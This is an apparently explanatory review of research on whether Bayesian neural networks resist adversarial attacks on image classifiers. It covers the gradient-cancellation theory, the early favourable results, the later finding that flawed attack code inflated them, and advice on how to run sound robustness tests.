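**Infinite width** is not essential for a fully connected network. Such a network uses its input $x$ only through the products $Wx$, where $W$ contains the first-layer weights. Let $W_\perp$ be the part of $W$ that acts on directions perpendicular to the data. As with $w_2$, training predictions do not depend on $W_\perp$, so its posterior equals its prior. At a point on the manifold, the off-manifold gradient is

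$$\nabla_\perp f(x) = W_\perp^\top \delta(x),$$

where $\delta(x)$ measures how strongly the output reacts to each first-layer unit and depends only on the other weights. If the prior is Gaussian with the same variance for all first-layer weights, $W_\perp$ is independent of $\delta$. The average gradient is then the product of their averages, and the average of $W_\perp$ is zero. This argument works at any width. It also covers averaged class probabilities, because turning scores into probabilities only changes $\delta$.

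The argument is less clear for convolutional networks. Bortolussi and colleagues extend their theorem to them, noting that the kernel may then give different weights $c_j$ to different pixels. The sum that has to vanish becomes $\sum_j c_j v_j x'_j$, with $x'$ a training input. It vanishes if the off-manifold direction is a pixel that is always black, but generally not if the off-manifold subspace runs diagonally across many pixels.

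The true posterior is much harder to obtain than the theorem implies. The cancellation occurs only if the draws range over the full prior width of $W_\perp$. A sampler that starts from a trained network and moves too little keeps nearly the same leftover weights in every draw. In variational inference, the fitted means of these weights start at random values and only the prior pulls them to zero, so part of the leftover remains if training stops early.

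A variational fit can underestimate the posterior's spread even after it has fully converged. Suppose the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ and determine $w_1 + w_2$ precisely, but give no information about $w_1 - w_2$. With standard normal priors, the slope off the line has a posterior standard deviation of 1. Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight cannot represent two weights that are individually uncertain but have a known sum. If the data make each weight's precision 100 times that of the prior when the other weight is held fixed, the fitted standard deviation of the slope is only 0.1, a tenth of the correct value. The mean slope is still zero, so the slopes still cancel on average.

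**A flat manifold** is the strongest assumption, and small departures from it can undo the result. If the line in the two-weight model moves up to $(t, 1)$ and the target becomes $t + 1$, the second input is constant but not zero, so the model can use it as an offset. The data then determine $w_2 = 1$, so every draw has nearly the same slope off the line and averaging does not cancel it. Subtracting the average input from all the data would solve this particular problem. A constant grey border around every image also prevents the cancellation unless the preprocessing turns grey into zero.

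No such fix exists for curvature. If the data lie on the parabola $(t, t^2)$ and the target is $t^2$, the model fits them perfectly with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. The parabola is horizontal at the origin, so the off-manifold direction there is vertical, and the slope in that direction is 1 in nearly every posterior draw. A more flexible network would leave this slope less certain, but under a prior that favours smooth functions, nearby data would still constrain it.

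Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds, because for many kernels only training points close to $x$ affect the prediction at $x$, and a small patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat. This argument is reasonable if the data are dense, but images are sparse in the input space. Melamed and colleagues found that a flat subspace needs 153 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance of MNIST, and 216 for CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% lies in the other directions and may carry information about the class. With tens of thousands of photographs, the smallest subspace that contains them all is probably the entire input space, in which case no direction satisfies the theorem exactly.

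A symmetric prior is easy to arrange because nearly everyone already uses Gaussians centred on zero. If the prior on $w_2$ had mean 0.5 instead, the average slope would be 0.5, and no amount of data on the axis would correct it. The 2020 argument used a uniform prior, which is the limit of a Gaussian as its width grows, but the repaired version works with Gaussians of any width.

### From a zero slope to a finite attack

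An attacker who moves an input a small distance $h$ off the manifold changes the averaged prediction by roughly $h$ times the slope, plus terms in higher powers of $h$. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem removes only the slope term.

In the two-weight model the higher terms are absent, because the model is linear. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), they can reverse the prediction. Take two noise-free training points on the horizontal axis, $(1, 0)$ with target 1 and $(-1, 0)$ with target −3, and leave out bias terms. With the kernel of this network, the posterior mean at a height $h$ above the first point is

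$$m(1, h) = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,(h - \arctan h).$$

The slope at $h = 0$ is zero, as the theorem requires. The prediction is 0.98 at a height of 0.5 and 0.86 at a height of 1, and it becomes negative at about 2.8. If the second target is −30 instead of −3, the sign changes at a height of about 0.75. The theorem sets no minimum distance from $h = 0$ for the sign change.

If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs, however far apart they are. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a narrower Gaussian prior lowers an upper bound on this constant for networks trained by variational inference. They then trained small networks on 5,000 MNIST digits. As the prior variance rose from 0.1 to 1 to 10, their estimate of the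 constant rose from 3.7 to 7.6 to 32.6, but accuracy under PGD with radius 0.1 went from 24% to 31% to 21%. They suggest that the prior may also affect the margin between the two most likely classes, which could offset a larger constant. All three priors are symmetric, so the cancellation argument gives no reason to prefer any of them.

FGSM poses another difficulty, which Carbone and colleagues acknowledge. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so shrinking the average gradient to a millionth of its size does not weaken the attack if the signs still point towards higher loss. A very small gradient stops FGSM only if its signs are uninformative or the computer rounds it to zero. Rounding is a numerical artifact that a careful attacker can avoid.

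With a finite number of draws, the signs do carry information. Bortolussi and colleagues state in Remark 1 that the mean of the off-manifold gradient vanishes but its variance does not. In the two-weight model, the slope has a standard deviation of 1, so the average slope over $M$ draws has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{M}$. The average of 100 stored draws is a fixed function with a typical slope of 0.1, and an attacker can compute that slope.

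The leftover grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a linear model has $\ell$ inputs that are always zero in training, and that their weights have prior standard deviation $s$. FGSM can shift the average of $M$ draws by about

$$\epsilon\,\ell\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi M}}.$$

For 700 unused inputs out of 784, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the usual scaling $s = 1/28$, the shift is 2.0 with a single draw and 0.2 with 100 draws. With a standard normal prior on every weight, the shift is 28 times as large, so even with 100 draws it is 5.6, more than enough to reverse a fairly confident prediction. Under the usual scaling, the shift grows with the number of unused inputs, and the number of draws has to grow in proportion to that number to keep the shift constant. If the network uses fresh draws for every prediction, the attacker can't know the signs in advance, and the same change does much less harm.

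An attack's strength also depends on which gradient the attacker follows. In both papers by Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues, the attacker averages the loss gradients of the individual draws. Feng and colleagues point out that, for the usual convex losses, this attack is weaker than one that follows the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The two-weight model shows how the two gradients can differ. At height $h$ above $(1, 0)$, the average squared error of the draws is $h^2$, so its gradient points away from the axis. The averaged prediction is still exactly right, so its loss has zero gradient. An attacker who follows the average of the draws' gradients therefore moves in a direction that does not change the averaged prediction.

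If the manifold is flat, both gradients vanish off it. But PGD can leave the manifold in one step, perhaps along a direction the network has learned from the data, and it then computes gradients at points the theorem does not cover. Feng and colleagues doubt that the theory explains the image experiments that Carbone and colleagues offered in its support, though they do not dispute it for infinite networks.

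### A test on a line

Bortolussi and colleagues tested for the cancellation in a setting built to meet the assumptions. The inputs have two coordinates and lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the target is $0.2\,x_1^2 - x_1$. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, by HMC or by ordinary training, and measured the gradient of the prediction at 70 points on the line. The table gives the average size of the gradient's off-manifold part. The noise level is the standard deviation that the Bayesian model assumes for the targets.

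| Hidden units | HMC, noise 0.1 | HMC, noise 0.25 | HMC, noise 0.4 | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.113 | 0.098 | 0.056 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.123 |

HMC gave a smaller gradient than ordinary training at every width. With 512 units and a noise level of 0.4, the average was 0.013 for HMC and 0.123 for ordinary training, and the largest value at any of the points was 0.036 against 0.249. The advantage depends on the noise level, since ordinary training's average was more than nine times HMC's at 0.4 but less than three times at 0.1. The gradient along the line was about 1.2 to 1.3 for HMC and 1.5 for ordinary training, so HMC kept most of the slope, as any model that has learned the target must.

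Bortolussi and colleagues report that the off-manifold gradient falls as the network gets wider, consistent with their limit theorem. At a noise level of 0.4, however, the average rises slightly between 16 and 64 units. The gradient also falls with width under ordinary training, by a factor of 3.5. If the prior gives both inputs the same variance, the exact posterior average is zero at every width, by the finite-width argument above. The remaining gradients would then be due more to too few draws or imperfect sampling than to too few hidden units.

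The test confirms that HMC can produce the cancellation where theory predicts it, but it covers only one off-manifold direction and doesn't include attacks on the networks. In an earlier experiment on two interleaved crescents of points, Carbone and colleagues also saw the average gradient shrink as they added hidden units and training data, but they didn't compare the results with standard networks.

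### Robustness through uncertainty

An older argument relies on uncertainty instead of cancellation. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it. For two classes, they call a prediction confident if its probability is above $1 - \epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ as a natural choice (here $\epsilon$ is a probability, not an attack radius). A wrong answer with 60% confidence does not count as adversarial, so the result is more about detecting doubtful inputs than classifying them correctly.

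The proof requires an ideal model to have two properties. First, the model must classify every training point with certainty and have all the symmetries of the data built in. If shifting a digit sideways never changes its label, for example, the model must give the same output for all shifted copies. These copies then count as extra training points. By continuity, each point has a small ball around it in which the prediction remains confident and correct.

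The other property is high epistemic uncertainty everywhere outside these balls. Gal and Smith measure it by

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathcal{H}\big[\mathbb{E}_w\,p(y \mid x, w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_w\,\mathcal{H}\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The difference is large when the draws are individually confident but disagree. It has to exceed the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1 - \epsilon$, which is 0.47 bits for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

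A short proof shows that no input can be adversarial. An input inside one of the balls gets the right label. For an input outside them, the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least $\mathcal{I}$, so the predicted probability lies between $\epsilon$ and $1 - \epsilon$ and the prediction is not confident.

For the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the argument requires only two training points. If the model treats all rotations of an input alike, one point from each sphere represents the whole sphere, and there can be no errors on the manifold. This result depends mostly on building the right symmetry into the model, and for photographs nobody can list all the changes that leave the label intact.

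Gal and Smith acknowledge that their result is not an existence proof. They show what would follow if a network had both properties, and the second property nearly assumes the conclusion. Whether uncertainty rises fast enough depends on the architecture and, for a Gaussian process, on the kernel. They leave open how this relates to the Lipschitz constant. The two-weight model is an example of the difficulty. The standard deviation of its prediction at height $h$ is $h$, so a small step off the axis produces hardly any disagreement.

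To see how close a real network can come to the ideal, Gal and Smith generated artificial digits from a model with two underlying coordinates, which let them calculate how likely each image was. Under HMC, uncertainty rose as images became less likely. A strong iterative attack with a radius of 0.1 changed the label of 14% of the images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. For a standard network, the figures were 52% and 3%. The attack used a new posterior draw for every gradient. This suits an ideal average over infinitely many draws, but it adds noise to the direction of the attack. Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST had "holes" in its uncertainty, regions far from the training data where the draws agreed. Gal and Smith searched these holes without gradients and found meaningless images that the network classified with high confidence.

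## Did Bayesian networks withstand attack when tested?

In the first tests on small images, Bayesian neural networks withstood attack much better than standard ones. They did no better than standard ones under the corrected attacks that Feng and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. But the corrected tests also used a larger attack radius, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

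### The favourable experiments

Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, with about 1.8 million weights in total, and their variational network had three hidden layers. They attacked 500 test images, using an attack radius of 0.1 and following the gradient averaged over 250 posterior draws. For comparison, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives the share of images that still received the right label.

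| Data and method | Random noise | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

These results include no standard network, but the journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues adds one. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units in three ways and attacked it with a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST, this time averaging the gradients of 50 draws. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack.

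| Data and method | Clean accuracy | Resisted FGSM | Resisted PGD | Resisted Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
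| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |

The ranking matches what the cancellation argument predicts, with the closest approximation to the posterior being the most robust. But the HMC network's robustness came with a seven-point drop in clean accuracy on MNIST. The measure may also slightly overstate that robustness. Bortolussi and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that changes the network's prediction, so an image that the network already gets wrong can count as resisting the attack. The HMC network's accuracy on the attacked digits could therefore be as low as 78%, which would still be more than twice the figure for ordinary training.

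The two papers also report different results for variational inference. At the same radius on the same dataset, it resisted PGD on 93.8% of digits in the 2020 paper and 50.8% in the journal version. The networks had different architectures, and the attacks averaged different numbers of draws, but so large a gap suggests that these scores depend heavily on the details of the test.

In a larger experiment, which appears in both papers, the same team varied width, depth, activation function and training settings to obtain more than 1,000 Bayesian networks, and compared them with standard networks under FGSM. For each image, they measured the largest change in any class probability, then averaged over the test images:

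$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big\lVert \bar p(x_j) - \bar p(\tilde x_j) \big\rVert_\infty,$$

where $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction and $\tilde x_j$ the attacked image. Among the more accurate standard networks, those with higher accuracy were less robust. Under HMC, accuracy and robustness rose together, and wider networks were more robust. Under variational inference on MNIST, more accurate networks tended to be less robust, though the trend was weaker than for standard networks. This experiment cannot rank the three methods, because each faced a different attack radius, which the team chose according to the method's average robustness.

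Bortolussi and colleagues then tried ZOO, an attack that does not need access to gradients. It queries the network at slightly different inputs and estimates each component of the gradient from the difference in loss,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + h e_j) - \mathcal{L}(x - h e_j)}{2h},$$

where $e_j$ changes only pixel $j$ and $h$ is a small step. ZOO was much less effective against Bayesian networks than against standard ones, and HMC again did best.

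### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking is a common reason that an attack misses an adversarial example within its radius. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read votes from scanned ballots, describes gradient masking as a wrong estimate of the gradient that makes a model look more robust than it is. The paper also notes that many defences that withstood FGSM and PGD were later defeated by attacks adapted to them.

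The 2020 results strongly hint at masking. Random noise reduced the accuracy of the HMC network on MNIST to 85.0%, while PGD left it at 97.0%. The noise stayed within the attack radius, so every image misclassified under it counts against the network's robust accuracy, which was therefore at most 85.0%. By the same reasoning, the upper bound for variational inference on Fashion-MNIST falls from 83.4%, the accuracy under FGSM, to 74.4%. PGD also reduced accuracy less than FGSM in three of the four rows, although it takes more steps towards the same goal.

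Carbone and colleagues took the success of random noise as confirmation that the gradients had vanished and gradient attacks were therefore ineffective. That may be right, but their interpretation doesn't establish whether a better search would find errors.

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), two of whom had worked on the 2020 paper, looked for such a search method in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their most successful method was a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random changes within the radius and measures how much each one raises the loss. It then picks pairs at random, keeps the change in each pair that raises the loss more, combines the changes it kept, alters some of the results at random and repeats.

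They tested networks trained by five approximate methods on MNIST, again with a radius of 0.1. HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that were still classified correctly after gradient attacks. Another attack used the gradients of a standard network trained to imitate the Bayesian one. This also worked considerably better than PGD on HMC networks, even though the attacker never queried the Bayesian network while altering the images. An attack with full access to a network should do at least as well as one that uses a copy, unless the network's own gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples.

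ZOO, the gradient-free attack used by Bortolussi and colleagues, did no better than PGD in these tests. However, this is weaker evidence because ZOO still relies on a gradient, which it estimates numerically from two queries. If the loss is so flat that both queries return the same number, the estimate is zero.

Yuan and colleagues still considered the HMC networks much more robust than standard networks had been in published results. The other methods offered less protection. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weight settings that ordinary training passes through, and networks trained with it fell to about 10% accuracy under PGD, no better than guessing.

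### Three faults in the code

Feng and colleagues found three faults in the published code, all of which weakened the attack.

One was that the code averaged the loss gradients of the individual draws, when it should have followed the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Let $p_i$ be the probability that draw $i$ gives to the correct label and $\mathcal{L}_i = -\log p_i$ its loss. The chain rule gives

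$$\nabla_x\left(-\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The correct attack therefore weights each draw by $p_i$, while the faulty one weights all draws equally. Suppose there are two classes and two draws, which give the correct label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The loss gradient of a draw is proportional to $1 - p_i$, so if the draws are otherwise equally sensitive to the input, the second draw's gradient is 99 times as large as the first's. With equal weighting, the attack mostly makes the second draw more wrong, although it is already fooled. The correct weighting gives both draws the same influence, so the attack can also affect the draw that is still correct.

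Another fault was numerical. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

With two classes, if the correct class leads by $z$, the loss rises at a rate of $1/(1 + e^z)$ as the lead shrinks. For a lead of 10, the rate is 0.000045. For a lead above about 104, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM and PGD then return the image unchanged.

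Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large share of the images, which they attribute to numerical overflow from very large scores. While constructing the attack, they divided the scores by 100, which turns a lead of 300, for example, into a lead of 3 and raises the rate from zero to 0.047. They then tested the altered images on the original network, so the rescaling only helped them find errors that were already there. Standard networks can also have zero gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traces those in ballot-reading networks to the limits of floating-point numbers, after training had made the networks' probabilities exactly 0 or 1.

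Saturated scores may also explain part of the result from the comparison of more than 1,000 networks. If the more accurate HMC networks were also more confident, their gradients would have been zero more often, and FGSM would have failed more often. The experiment does not distinguish these failures from real robustness.

The remaining fault was applying softmax twice. Attack software usually takes scores as input and applies softmax when it computes the loss. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so its output has already gone through a softmax. Unless someone removes the extra step, the software applies softmax to these probabilities as if they were scores. For example, scores of 10 and 0 give the correct class a probability of 0.99995, but a second softmax reduces it to 0.73.

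The calculation below shows the effect on the gradient with respect to the lead in that two-class example.

| Lead of the correct class | Rate with one softmax | Rate with two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000024 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −10 | 0.99995 | 0.000066 |

At a lead of 10, almost no gradient remains, but the second softmax only halves a gradient that was already tiny. Its effect is far greater on inputs the network already gets wrong. In this example it shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, which does not by itself stop an attack based on the signs of the gradient. It does bring the gradient closer to being rounded to zero, and it changes how much each draw counts when the code averages gradients. Feng and colleagues do not report how much each of the three faults contributed.

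### Results after the correction

With all three faults corrected, 40 steps of PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 2.2%, compared with the reported 97.0%, and the variational inference network's to 0.07%, compared with the reported 93.8%. On clean images, the two networks scored 95.9% and 97.4%, respectively. Under FGSM, the variational network kept 51.5% accuracy and the HMC network only 11.6%. This reverses their order under PGD, so a one-step attack such as FGSM can produce a misleading ranking.

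These figures do not isolate the effect of the faults. The reported results used a radius of 0.1 and 15 steps, while Feng and colleagues used 0.3 and 40, and tripling the radius makes any network easier to fool. They also re-tested the figures from 2020, not the lower ones in the journal version. They give no corrected result for the original networks at 0.1.

Another re-test, which kept the radius fixed, examined a 2021 proposal by Zhang and colleagues to make variational networks more robust by adding a penalty during training. Their code applied softmax twice and computed each gradient from one randomly chosen draw. It also used a PGD step thousands of times larger than the radius, so every step either moved a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other or left it where it was. At a radius of 0.3, correcting the attack reduced accuracy from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM and from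 3.6% to 0.04% under PGD. The faults had clearly inflated the scores, but the network had already failed under the faulty PGD attack.

Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in a third project, a 2021 paper by Wicker and others on certified robustness. The paper reported 40% robust accuracy for HMC on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.1, but Feng and colleagues estimate that the corrected figure is around 6%. If they are right, these faults can account for most of an apparent advantage even when the radius is unchanged.

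### Newly trained networks

Feng and colleagues trained their own four-layer convolutional networks to test whether better Bayesian networks would resist attack. They tested HMC, variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and function-space variational inference, which fits the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights. They attacked the averaged prediction with 40 steps of PGD, using a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. They computed each attack step from ten posterior draws and each prediction from 100.

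| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion, clean | Fashion, FGSM | Fashion, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 32.79% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 18.45% | 5.37% |
| Variational inference | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 13.95% | 5.50% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 23.93% | 5.45% |
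| Standard network | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 34.73% | 8.02% |

Under PGD, every network scored below the 10% expected from random guessing. The standard network had the highest score on both datasets, though Feng and colleagues see no significant difference. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a much larger network, and an attack radius of 8/255. The three Bayesian methods scored between 4.2% and 5.3% under PGD, compared with 4.7% for the standard network. HMC required too much computation at this size.

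On CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference kept 43.9% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 24.0% for the standard network. This large advantage disappeared entirely under PGD, so anyone who tested only with FGSM would have reported a Bayesian advantage that did not hold under the other attack.

When every model scores near zero at a given radius, a moderate advantage can't be detected. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at smaller radii, varying the prior, the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of training. Robust accuracy differed considerably between random starts and settings, and they did not find Bayesian networks markedly more robust. This is the most relevant evidence against a moderate benefit. It is also a reason to distrust comparisons of one Bayesian network with one standard network at a small radius, since training settings could account for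 the gap.

It is unclear how well these networks represent the true posterior. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images, discarded the first 100 draws and kept the next 100. Izmailov and colleagues used far more computation for their reference samples. Feng and colleagues report a test accuracy of about 96% for this configuration in their appendix, but 99.26% in their results. They leave open whether larger networks trained with HMC would be robust.

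### Comparing the tests

The next table lists the HMC tests on MNIST. "Original" means the 2020 paper and "journal" means its extended version. The last two columns cover the re-test and the new networks of 2024.

| | Original | Journal | Re-test | New networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PGD steps | 15 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Architecture | Two hidden layers of 1,024 units | One hidden layer of 512 units | Model from the earlier work | Four-layer convolutional network |
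| Gradient | Average over draws | Average over draws | Loss of averaged prediction | Loss of averaged prediction |
| What counts as robust | Correct label | Attack unsuccessful | Correct label | Correct label |
| Result for HMC | 97.0% | 86.4% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Result for standard network | None | 33.4% | None | 1.1% |

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because anyone can check that the network mislabels the altered image, whatever method produced it. The results at a radius of 0.3 therefore settle the question for the networks Feng and colleagues attacked. At 0.1, the high scores from 2020 are only upper limits on robust accuracy, and random noise has already lowered some of them. In the HMC networks Yuan and colleagues trained, the genetic algorithm also found errors that PGD had missed. Fully connected HMC networks may still have a smaller real advantage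 at 0.1. Averaging gradients can only weaken an attack on several draws, so this fault favoured the Bayesian networks in every comparison with a standard one.

Feng and colleagues criticise the experiments but not the theorem, whose conditions no image experiment meets. The journal version of the original paper, published in 2025 after the critique, keeps the favourable image results and does not cite Feng and colleagues. The original team does not appear to have published a reply.

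Several other tests from 2021 gave conflicting results. In his doctoral thesis at Oxford, Arno Blaas compared an HMC network with a standard one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness. Feng and colleagues credit him with the first negative evidence. Pang and colleagues reported surprising robustness for VGG, a deep convolutional architecture, trained with two forms of variational inference. Uchendu and colleagues found only marginal improvements for variational versions of VGG and DenseNet. Neither team released code, so Feng and colleagues could not check for the faults they had found elsewhere. They did, however, break networks of their own that used one of Pang and colleagues' two methods.

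### What a sound test requires

Most of these problems are not specific to Bayesian networks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used 2019 checklist in which Carlini and others advise researchers to adapt the attack to the defence, use several different attacks and verify that each has converged. Feng and colleagues add advice for Bayesian networks. Their main points, with reasons, are as follows.

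- Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, and remove any second softmax.
- Keep the random parts of the model, such as dropout, switched on during the attack, but fix the normalisation layers. Otherwise the output for one image depends on which other images happen to be in the same batch.
- Monitor the gradients. If they are zero, the attack is doing nothing.
- Increase the radius until the model fails. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance on balanced classes. A higher score means that the attack is broken.
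- If the model still resists, attack a single network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed draws. This removes the randomness that may be hiding a usable gradient.

If PGD fails even then, Feng and colleagues recommend AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD, one of which uses a loss based on differences between class scores. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable scored significantly lower when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020. Feng and colleagues did not need it because PGD had already broken all their networks.

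The attack's step size also matters. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares a Bayesian network, an ensemble and a standard network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using ten PGD steps of 1/255, which can change a pixel by at most 0.039. That is enough for the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, or 0.031, but not for a radius of even 0.1 on MNIST. Results reported at any nominal radius above 0.039 would overstate robustness.

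### Tests since the re-examination

Several newer tests still rely on FGSM alone. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) proposes a method that needs about as much computation as a single network because it varies only a small part of the weights. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, it did better than a single network but slightly worse than methods that vary all the weights, including an ensemble. The paper attributes those methods' lead to greater diversity among their weights. This result is weak evidence of robustness, because Bayesian networks have also shown an advantage under FGSM on CIFAR-10 that vanished under PGD.

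Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied how the prior affects robustness to attack. They used HMC to train networks with 16 hidden units to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, then attacked each posterior draw separately with FGSM. With the usual Gaussian prior, the attack changed no draw's predicted label in 58% of cases and every draw's label in 15%. With a prior that shrinks most weights strongly but lets a few remain large, the figures were 76% and 3%.

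The cancellation argument does not predict this difference, since both priors are symmetric around zero. A more direct explanation is that strong shrinkage leaves the attacker fewer inputs to exploit. The test set had only 114 patients, and the experiment included no standard network. It also measured the robustness of individual draws, which may differ from that of the averaged prediction.

Other recent work assumes that Bayesian networks need defending. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests variational networks with 50 steps of PGD and with a stronger attack by Feng and colleagues to evaluate robust training methods. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) develops attacks for Bayesian models in general, from linear regression to a neural network, and uses sampling to estimate the required gradients.

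No published test seems to have measured the accuracy of large pretrained Bayesian models under adversarial attack. A full posterior over all of a large model's weights would take far too much computation, so researchers keep the original weights fixed and add a small set of trainable ones, called a low-rank adapter. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both text and images, describes how to place a distribution over the adapter's weights and average predictions over draws from it.

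There is little reason to expect gradient cancellation to protect adapted models, because every draw of such a model shares the same pretrained weights and any weakness they cause.

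## Does any protection come from Bayesian inference, or from averaging and weight penalties?

A Bayesian neural network differs from a standard one in several ways besides having a posterior. Its prior acts as a penalty on the weights, it averages many networks, and it may use new random draws for every prediction. Other methods have some or all of these features without Bayesian inference.

| Model | Weight penalty | Averages several predictions | New randomness for each prediction | Posterior |
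|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Optional | No | No | No |
| MAP solution | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deep ensemble | Optional | Yes | No | No |
| Network with injected noise | Optional | Optional | Yes | No |
| Bayesian network, stored draws | Yes, through the prior | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bayesian network, fresh draws | Yes, through the prior | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A comparison is evidence that the posterior itself provides robustness only if both sides have the same weight penalty, do the same amount of averaging and use randomness in the same way. They must also match in architecture, training data, clean accuracy and attack strength. The image experiments that favoured Bayesian networks did not match all of these. In the journal version of their paper, for instance, Bortolussi and colleagues gave all three training methods the same hidden layer, but compared an average over many draws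 with one standard network. The HMC network was also seven points less accurate on clean digits.

### The same predictions without a posterior

The cancellation theorem concerns the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, and a non-Bayesian method called kernel ridge regression makes exactly the same predictions. It looks for a single function of the form $f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$ and chooses the coefficients $a$ to minimise

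$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\, a^\top K a,$$

where $K$ without arguments is the table of kernel values for the training inputs. The first term measures the fit, and the second penalises the size of the function as the kernel measures it. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$K\big[(K + \lambda I)\,a - y\big] = 0, \qquad \text{which } a = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y \text{ solves.}$$

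With $\lambda = \sigma^2$, these are the coefficients of the posterior mean. The two methods give the same prediction at every input, including attacked ones, so both have zero off-manifold slope and an attack that fools one also fools the other.

The Gaussian process adds a variance to each prediction, but this does not necessarily change any labels. In a two-class problem where the posterior of the score is symmetric around its mean, averaging the class probabilities moves them towards 50% but never across it, so the averaged prediction has the same label as the mean score. In this case, the variance can help to flag a doubtful input but cannot correct its label.

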